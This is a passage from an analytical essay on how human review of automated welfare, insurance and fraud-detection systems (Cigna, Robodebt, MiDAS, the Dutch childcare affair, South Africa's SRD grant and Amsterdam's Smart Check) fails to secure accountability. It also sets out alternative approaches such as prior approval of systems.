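Fast reviews don't prove that the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for unnecessary or harmful care. But a doctor who never opened the file could not notice when the list was wrong about a patient.

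Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that he lacked vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would be hard to document without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor's decision suggests that giving reviewers more time is not enough if they apply the same bad rule.

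Cigna had a financial reason to make review quick. Processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. Signing refusals in batches removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per refusal, and it added the test. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would never be reconsidered.

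### A flag without a reason

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare allowance applications for the risk of error or fraud, and employees checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these employees received no information about why an application had scored highly. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Employees therefore could not tell when nationality had raised a score, or correct for it.

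The childcare benefits affair involved much more than this model. Separate anti-fraud teams investigated parents in groups, often because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. The authority also interpreted the law as requiring it to reclaim a whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, even if only a small amount was missing. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused many parents a repayment plan because it had labelled them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

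If employees had known why the model flagged an application, they could have cleared more of the parents who had done nothing wrong. But a parent who had made a small mistake would still have had to repay the whole year's allowance, however carefully an employee read the file.

Parents' lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament took years to uncover what had happened. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month, although Mark Rutte, the prime minister, led the next one. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine went to the state, and the parents had to seek compensation through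 a separate scheme.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is assigning more of its own staff to review Universal Credit claims flagged by a model it was testing in November 2026. If the department hides the model's output from these employees, as it does with benefit advances, they can't simply defer to a high score. But they would also get no help finding whatever the model had picked up, which could be a problem if they have only a few minutes for each claim.

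The test's value will depend on whether the department compares the model with random selection, since its existing reviews show no visible gain over chance. If the model found errors in a larger share of reviews, staff could find the same number of errors while reviewing fewer people whose claims were correct. With over 900,000 reviews a year, even a modest improvement could spare tens of thousands of people. The harm a review does to the claimant matters too. A wrongly selected claimant who keeps getting paid during the review is much better off than the families whose child benefit HM Revenue & Customs stopped.

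### Little human involvement, or none

Some agencies let software make accusations by itself, much as Uber let it suspend drivers. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on software alone in some cases and involved staff in others, and it later published error rates for both.

In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

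Under pressure from a lawsuit and politicians, the agency reviewed the fraud findings that the system had produced up to August 2015.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were wrong, though some of these claimants may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. About 85% of findings were wrong when the software acted alone, compared with about 44% when a person took part.

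If the two groups of cases had been alike before anyone looked at them, the formula for reviewers implies that staff must have cleared at least 86% of the wrong findings. Reviewers have done far worse in most experiments, which is a reason to doubt that the groups were alike. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. People who answered the questionnaire, for example, may have been more likely to reach an employee, and their answers would have given that employee more information. The comparison therefore supports involving a human but can't establish how much the human contributed, and more than two in five fraud accusations were false even with a human involved.

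After claimants had spent years in court, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on very simple arithmetic. Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. From 2015 the government divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and truthfully reports no earnings while he claims benefits in the second half. His average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits.

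Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes from jobs several years earlier, and the government used the average if they sent none. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people this way.

From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals spotted the flaw and cancelled debts, because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The government kept using the method on other people. It did not appeal against the tribunal's decisions, so the question did not reach a court that could have settled it for everyone. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded that the debt had no legal basis.

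The government repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action in 2020 for a further A$112 million. In 2023 a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. The commissioner referred several people for possible civil or criminal action, in a chapter withheld from the public. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

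### A human only on appeal

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and it remains the main support for working-age adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8 million people. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases and their bank accounts. If an applicant's account receives more than R624 in a month, the software refuses the grant for that month.

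The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. Researchers at the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, report that an "alternative income source" accounted for 71% of respondents' refusals. Respondents described 230 of the payments that had caused them to fail the check. Only 31 were earnings from work, and 51 were money they were holding for someone else. One applicant's mother, who sewed clothes for members of her church, was sometimes paid through the applicant's bank account.

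The survey relied on self-reported income, and the institute was one of the organisations suing the government over the grant. The survey also deliberately sampled people who had missed the grant, so its figures don't describe applicants in general.

Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting information they had not given in their original application. Howson and colleagues describe an appeal as rerunning the same automated checks, but the government told The Citizen that a tribunal of independent professionals decided the appeals. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a tribunal that couldn't accept new evidence, such as a letter from the applicant's mother, would have no more information than the software about whose money it was.

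The government said that about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals succeeded. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations suing the government told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed and that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of applicants. A 2021 estimate put false refusals at about 35%. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, a 2% success rate would mean that appeals corrected at most 6% of those errors. The real proportion of wrongful refusals among appeals is unknown, but it would have to be very low for appeals to have caught most of them.

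In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared much of the system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Judge Leonard Twala found that the government databases were out of date and that the "fully automated" bank check was unfair and unreasonable. He ruled that only regular earnings, or regular support to which a person has a legal right, should count towards the limit. He also ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and to allow new evidence on appeal.

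The National Treasury argued that a scheme this large needs strong protection against fraud, and that bank records are the most reliable evidence of what someone receives. The government conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow, and the Treasury suggested that a wider one that allowed new evidence would deal with wrongful refusals. Twala accepted that safeguards were necessary, but thought that even a better appeal would come too late for people who needed the money to eat.

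He also concluded that the government had kept the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The government disputes this finding, but the budget gives it some support. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify. Paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, and the budget for 2024–25 was R33.6 billion. Even if the software and the appeals had worked perfectly, the money would have run out before the middle of the financial year if everyone eligible had applied.

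The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The social development department says it can't finalise the policy meant to replace the grant until the court rules.

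Legal scholar Mark Gaffley stresses in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that automated decisions of this kind are not inherently unlawful. Twala's judgment is consistent with this, since much of his criticism would also apply to a clerk who counted every deposit as income and refused to hear an explanation.

### What no reviewer could have repaired

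A reviewer with enough time, the full file and real authority would have helped people in all of these systems. But each system also had a fault that lay outside any individual case.

| System | What a good reviewer could have corrected | What the reviewer could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | A person in the wrong profile | The shortage of help for unemployed people |
| Cigna's PXDX | A refusal that the patient's record contradicted | The decision to add a test to the list |
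| Dutch childcare benefits | A false suspicion of fraud | The demand for a whole year's allowance over a small error |
| MiDAS | A false finding of fraud | The fourfold penalty |
| Robodebt | A debt that payslips disproved | The use of averages for everyone else |
| South African grant | A deposit that was not income | A budget far too small for everyone eligible |

In Poland, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in a support programme in 2011, before profiling began. About 90% of the unemployed belonged to a legal priority group before the reform, so staff were already choosing among people with a strong claim to help. The profiles made that rationing more uniform and perhaps harder to see. If clerks had moved everyone from profile III to profile II, those people would have gained the right to apply for more kinds of help, but the number of places would not have increased.

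Robodebt is the clearest case of successful reviews leaving a bad policy in place. Tribunal members had the facts and authority they needed and reached the right answer, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. In South Africa, appeals could not take new facts into account, so they failed even the people who used them. Proper hearings would fix many wrongful refusals there, but better hearings in Australia would have done little for the many people who never appealed.

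Where humans stood in the process is a poor guide to how much harm a system did. Dutch employees examined flagged applications by hand, yet the affair ruined families and brought down a government. PXDX involved almost no human judgement, but its refusals typically cost patients a few hundred dollars. The size of the penalty, the number of people affected and whether they had savings mattered at least as much as the review. Within a single system, more human involvement may still reduce errors, judging by the Michigan figures.

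The harm was also easier to discover in some systems than in others. Someone who gets a demand for a debt they don't owe knows something is wrong and may look for a lawyer. A Polish jobseeker in profile III might never have learned what help a different profile would have brought. That may help explain why a rights group and auditors, rather than many individual lawsuits, did much to expose the scoring.

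People inside several of these institutions raised doubts early. Cigna executives asked the company's lawyers whether such quick refusals were legal, and the lawyers approved them. A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote in 2017 that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, more than three years before the government resigned. In 2014, Australian officials had legal advice against averaging, but the government went on to use the method for more than four years.

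## Why human review often leaves no one answerable

Australian tribunal members cancelled Robodebt debts one case at a time. A Royal Commission later questioned ministers and officials and held the government to account for the scheme. Agencies mostly design human review to correct individual decisions, as the tribunal did. Critics argue that such review can also make it less likely that ministers and officials will be questioned about the system itself.

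### Correcting a decision and answering for it

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He therefore defines it narrowly, as a relationship whose parts an observer can look for. An actor, such as an official or an agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a parliament, court, auditor, professional body or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be fines, and the forum need not be able to impose them itself, as many ombudsmen can't. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

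This definition excludes several things that agencies call accountability. An agency that publishes how its model works is being transparent, which helps a forum but doesn't create one. Consulting claimants before launching a system lets them participate, but at that stage the agency has not yet done anything it could answer for.

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency flags a woman whom it pays correctly. An employee opens her file, finds a payslip that explains the discrepancy and clears her. The agency has corrected its mistake, but nobody has told her why the model picked her, and she has had no chance to ask. The employee probably answers to a supervisor, but perhaps mainly for the number of files finished in a day. Conversely, an auditor could make the head of the agency defend the model in public, and a minister could then dismiss him, without anyone reopening the woman's file.

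If she could have only one, she would presumably choose the correction. Accountability matters more to the people the agency has not flagged yet. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often change their policies in advance. An agency that has to explain 4,000 wrong flags therefore has a reason to produce fewer.

Public bodies were hard to hold to account long before they used statistical models. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people shape a policy that outsiders can't tell who contributed what, and some of them have left by the time it fails. Green acknowledges an old worry that judges, police officers and social workers use their discretion in arbitrary or biased ways. Because accountability was already imperfect without software, critics of human review need to show that relying on a reviewer makes it worse, or leaves a gap where people believe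 there is a safeguard.

### The reassurance in 41 policies

Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made by machines alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He objects that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, and that the policies nevertheless persuade legislators and the public that flawed systems are safe to use. If both are true, these systems continue to do harm and fewer people look for it.

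The evidence for the first premise is strong for bail judges but weaker for the call workers in Allegheny County, who resisted many faulty scores. Green accepts that better training and design might improve review, but he considers it an open question by how much.

Green supports the second premise with official documents and court rulings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

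The court has a partial defence, because its finding that the score made no difference concerned only one defendant's sentence, and a second opinion can be useful even if it usually confirms the first. But Green disputes the court's assumption that judges could give a doubtful score the right weight. He also cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review when critics objected.

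Green goes too far when he argues that policymakers should improve or stop using any algorithm they wouldn't trust without many overrides. Four in five of the imaginary agency's flags are wrong, yet the model finds wrong payments ten times as often as chance. It would be a reasonable way to choose which files an employee should read, though a terrible way to decide who loses money. An agency that uses it to choose files should expect frequent overrides. Green's argument is much stronger against an agency that treats a flag as a decision and relies on an employee's signature to check it.

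A weak reviewer might be worse than none. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority can give a system false legitimacy. A reviewer who clears even a minority of the wrong flags helps the people whose flags are cleared. But weak review harms claimants overall if it keeps in use a system that the agency would otherwise have withdrawn, or if it deprives them of legal protections worth more than those corrections. Nobody seems to have measured how often false legitimacy has either effect, so Green's second premise is plausible but rests on examples.

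### Blame for the nearest person

In 2020, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. According to Green, the police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies were responsible for putting it into use, but the department punished the officers who had acted on its output.

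Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over it. Elish argues that although designers, managers and operators share control of a complex system, attention after an accident goes to the operator, who was there, so designers and managers have less to explain.

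One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish argues that the operators' mistakes made sense given what the control room displayed, though she does not claim they were blameless.

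The same thing happened more quickly in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, four years after prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

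Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault and investigators had already worked for months when the story became public. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and she studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Both limits matter for benefits and credit, where a wrong refusal rarely makes the news. In the Dutch childcare affair and Robodebt, governments did eventually take the blame.

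Experiments suggest that the tendency extends beyond accidents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 1,801 people judged a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a person or an AI. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In one experiment, the human's share rose from about half to about two-thirds. Participants apparently did this because they thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise, and they did it even when they imagined being the human themselves.

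Those participants may not have been wrong. An AI can't be ashamed or lose its job, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people responsible rather than machines. The difficulty is deciding which people to hold responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues varied the teammate, so their results don't establish how much responsibility participants would have shifted to the managers who assembled the team.

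People may also blame the person harmed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an injury, for example by cloning a voice in a fake kidnapping. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person who had used the system. That range is too wide to support a precise claim, and none of the cases involved a public agency. But agencies have similar opportunities to blame the victim. Michigan's could cite the questionnaire a claimant never answered, and Australia's could cite the payslips a man had not kept.

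An agency still has reason to put officials' names on its decisions. A court can ask a named official how long she had to decide, what was on her screen and who set her targets, and her answers lead to the manager. A professional body can also discipline a doctor who signs refusals for an insurer, but it can't discipline software. Bovens considers it fairest to judge each official by what that official contributed, which only works if the court or other forum keeps asking questions after it has identified an official.

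*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that by putting a human in the loop, organisations can avoid analysing whether a technology suits the job at all, and leave that to workers' professional judgement. Workers then get the blame for a decision their employer should have made before they started. Legislators can limit this. Nguyen and colleagues note that a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination claims involving automated decisions divides fault between a system's developers and deployers.

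### When nobody could have known

Some philosophers worry about a different outcome, in which blame doesn't fall on the wrong person because there is no right person. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator can't control it.
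3. For some of the harm such machines cause, nobody can justly be held responsible.

Ordinary products don't create this gap. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, and if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns from the traffic in a tower block and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and the building's owner never chose those settings either.

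Matthias gives two reasons why having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it won't work. The stronger one is that a person can't supervise a machine that has more information or works much faster. The other, in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, is that the machine is meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if every machine came with one. This second reason doesn't readily apply to a benefits office, which has employees and uses the model to decide where to send them.

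The second premise fits many agency systems badly. Developers typically train a fraud model on old cases, fix its settings and later replace it with a new version, and somebody can approve each version. The agency may still be unable to predict what the model will do with a particular claimant, but it can find out how often the model's flags are wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a high success rate for lifts in general does not guarantee against a particular error. That objection may persuade the executive on the 34th floor, but the agency is choosing a system for 100,000 people and needs to know the error rate to choose responsibly. Matthias almost concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning.

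An agency can also owe people an explanation for an error that no employee could have foreseen, and legal responsibility often doesn't depend on individual fault. As Bovens explains, a court can hold an organisation responsible without working out which official did what, although most European countries exempt the state from criminal liability. The institution that uses the software remains legally responsible for it. Michigan paid for the false accusations its software generated, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority that used the model.

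This reply leaves part of Matthias's worry unresolved. A settlement can compensate people without giving them an explanation, which requires someone who understands the system. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that naming a responsible manager is not enough if that manager can neither understand nor change the system. If the agency bought its model from a company that keeps the details secret, the agency's head may have a legal duty to answer but be able to explain very little.

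### A supervisor with little to do

A system becomes harder to supervise as it gets better. Ji cites work by Zerilli and colleagues (2019) on this "control problem". People who watch a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it carefully, so they are badly prepared to notice when it fails.

At the imaginary agency, a reviewer now reads 20 flagged files a day, about 16 of them wrongly flagged. If the model improved until only one flag in a hundred was wrong, she would see one wrong flag a week. To catch it, she would have to read the other 99 files just as carefully, while growing used to the flags being right. If she upheld the wrong flag and a tribunal later asked her why, she might have no reason to give except the flag itself.

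The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony in 1983. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check the machine. Green adds that judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. Skills also fade when people don't use them. Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work normally, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft suddenly had to fly by hand. They misjudged a stall that pilots can normally correct, and in less than five minutes the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

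The control problem is worst when a system is accurate enough for staff to trust but still makes many serious mistakes. It is not the main problem with most of the fraud systems described so far, because they are wrong so often that a reviewer who knows this has good reason to check their flags. If a machine makes far fewer mistakes than any official, a bored reviewer does little damage. With one wrong flag in a hundred, 50 of the agency's 5,000 flags would be wrong instead of 4,000.

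Reviewing files also differs from flying because an official can take an extra hour or telephone the claimant, if her manager lets her, and a department can give people a part of the work that the machine doesn't do. The problem is therefore an argument against having someone watch a reliable machine and wait for it to go wrong, but not against having an official gather new evidence.

### Four hundred and eight hundred

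Even an alert reviewer sees one file at a time. Suppose an agency correctly pays two groups of 10,000 people each. Its model wrongly flags 400 people in the first group and 800 in the second, and reviewers clear 60% of the wrong flags in each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly paid claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 4% | 8% |
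| Still wrongly flagged after review | 160 | 320 |

Each of the 1,200 files contains something that could justify a second look, such as earnings that jump from month to month, so a reviewer who asks whether the flag was reasonable can answer yes every time. Any unfairness lies in the difference between 4% and 8%, which a reviewer can't see in any single file.

If 20 reviewers share the work equally, each gets 60 of these files, about 20 from the first group and 40 from the second. An observant reviewer might notice the imbalance, but she doesn't see the 18,800 people the model didn't flag, so she can't tell whether the second group is simply twice as large.

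Reviewers who treat both groups alike also preserve the ratio. They reduce the difference from 400 people to 160, which is a real benefit, but someone in the second group is still twice as likely to end up wrongly flagged. To equalise the groups, the reviewers would have to clear 80% of the wrong flags in the second group and 60% in the first. If the files are otherwise similar, that means treating people with the same evidence differently.

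The agency might be able to defend the pattern if, for example, people in the second group do more shift work and wrong payments are more common when earnings are irregular. It would then have to explain why honest shift workers should face twice the risk of a false accusation, and say whether a different model would spread that risk better. The employee who reads the files can't answer those questions, and nobody asks her to. Britain's IMA watchdog had to compare groups to discover that the Department for Work and Pensions' model referred foreign nationals more often.

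An auditor who looks at totals can find such a pattern with fairly little data. By the usual statistical test, sampling about 550 correctly paid people from each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 8%. The same auditor could easily miss the woman whose payslip was in the wrong folder. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly observe that managers who review only a system's overall performance notice harm to individuals late. Case review also gives auditors the records they need of which flags were wrong. The argument from scale is sound, but it establishes only that reviewing files can't replace examining the system.

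### Who is in the loop

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares some claims about human oversight to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. Humanwashing means using a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible while leaving out what the human actually does.

One criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" starts with the word "loop". In early work on remotely operated robots, information travelled from the machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions travelled back to the machine. A person could join that circuit and change what the machine did next. Decision systems usually lack such a return path. They take in information about a claimant and can issue a refusal without receiving any response from the claimant. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" has merely been told what is going on.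 The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they have only information.

Companies can also have legal reasons to say that a human is involved in their systems. Wilson and colleagues mention a proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have benefited from saying that a human played a role in its product without giving further details.

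They suggest asking whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of it. Cigna would struggle to show such evidence for its batch refusals. A doctor signed each one, but the company's own documents suggest there was no time for medical judgement.

*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't estimate how many claims of human oversight are empty. Wilson and colleagues are also too quick to suspect humanwashing is probable wherever a human reviewer has no evident effect, since an agency may have good reviewers whom nobody has tested. Still, it is fair to expect an agency to test its reviewers if it wants the public to rely on them.

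Wilson and colleagues also note that people rarely describe the person affected by a decision as being in the loop. This supports Ji's complaint that discussions of oversight focus on the professional at the screen. Someone who is ill or short of money often gets more from an official who checks the file than from an invitation to examine a model, so a defender of review could answer that the professional is there for the claimant's sake. But the official works for the agency, and the claimant usually can't question her or even learn that she exists.

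Some computer scientists have tried to give affected people a larger part through "recourse", which means telling them what they could change to get a different result. Ji objects that recourse normally takes the system's target for granted. Good recourse, like good human review, can correct an outcome without making anyone answer for the rule. The woman whom a model flagged for applying after midnight might learn that she should apply at noon. She would get her money, but the agency would not have to defend treating midnight applications as suspicious.

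### If reviewers never missed a mistake

To separate complaints about bad reviewing from complaints about relying on review, suppose the agency's reviewers are perfect. They clear all 4,000 wrong flags and uphold the 1,000 right ones. Green's first premise is then false, and the control problem disappears. Nobody loses money because of a wrong flag, so a manager has no wrongful refusals to blame on the staff.

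The 4,000 still had to wait, and some had to find documents or explain their private lives to a stranger. In the example of the two groups, honest people in the second still face this twice as often. The model still misses 1,000 wrong payments, including any underpayments. The head of the agency has not had to explain to anyone why it investigates four correctly paid people for each wrong payment it finds, or whether a different threshold would be better. Green claims that oversight policies reduce the accountability of agency leaders even when the oversight works. He has a point here, because an agency whose reviewers catch every error can easily persuade a parliamentary committee that there is nothing to discuss.

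These remaining complaints are about using review as the only safeguard. Getting rid of the reviewers would not meet any of them. The agency would wrongly penalise 4,000 people instead of delaying them, and its head would be no more answerable than before, unless the public outcry forced an inquiry. (That may be roughly what happened in Australia, but it is a cruel way to obtain accountability.)

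Some human review leaves claimants worse off than no review would. If a reviewer corrects almost nothing, and her signature takes away a claimant's right to an explanation or makes a court less willing to examine the software, an openly automated decision that kept those protections would be better. To tell whether its own review does this harm, an agency has to know how many wrong flags its reviewers clear and what claimants lose because the law treats the decision as human. It can't tell just by checking that a human signed each decision.

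## Alternatives to reviewing decisions one by one

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency flags a woman whose wages vary from month to month with her hospital shifts. She has declared everything, but the model treats uneven earnings as a sign of fraud, and the agency stops her payments. A good reviewer would restart them, but she would still owe a late fee on her rent, and the review wouldn't help other shift workers whom the model flags for the same reason. Reformers have proposed several ways to make somebody responsible for the model as well as for her case, most of which would let the agency keep its reviewers.

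### Approval before use

Green wants the main check to come before an agency uses a system. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which the agency's leaders must justify the system and elected politicians or the public then decide whether the agency may use it.

The agency first writes a report. Some uses fail at once, however accurate the software is, and Green gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. For any other use, the agency has to assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the cost of a mistake. Green combines the two answers like this:

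| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that they can do their assigned job. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then tests with the staff who would use the system, then monitoring once it is live. Until the agency has this evidence, he would assume that human oversight doesn't work.

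The agency then publishes its report for approval. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's consent before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses the department's report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

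The head of the imaginary agency would have to tell elected politicians that four in five flags are wrong and explain why that is acceptable. The politicians might well accept it, because benefit claimants are a minority, suspected fraudsters are an even less popular one, and neither group has enough votes to block the decision.

### A careful model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did much of what Green asks for in the first stage when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the code and the results. Investigators could demand applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

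The model used 15 pieces of information about each application, none of which stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city first tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the flags without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures for this first version show that a model can look biased against either of two groups, depending on how bias is measured.

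| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks unfair to Dutch applicants in the third row and unfair to everyone else in the other rows. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To do this, it changed how much weight the model gave to past cases involving people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The gap between those groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

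In 2023 the city used the model on about 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people, reversing its original bias. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. Over half of the training cases were labelled as meriting investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. With so few applications, chance could account for some of the reversal.

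Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The safeguards worked in one respect, since the city dropped a bad model before it affected many people. But Amsterdam skipped Green's second stage. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, the city went ahead over the objections of its Participation Council, which represents welfare clients. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and did not vote on it.

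A vote at that point might easily have approved Smart Check, because its figures looked good until the city used it on live cases. An elected body would therefore do better to approve such a system temporarily and say in advance which live results would end the approval.

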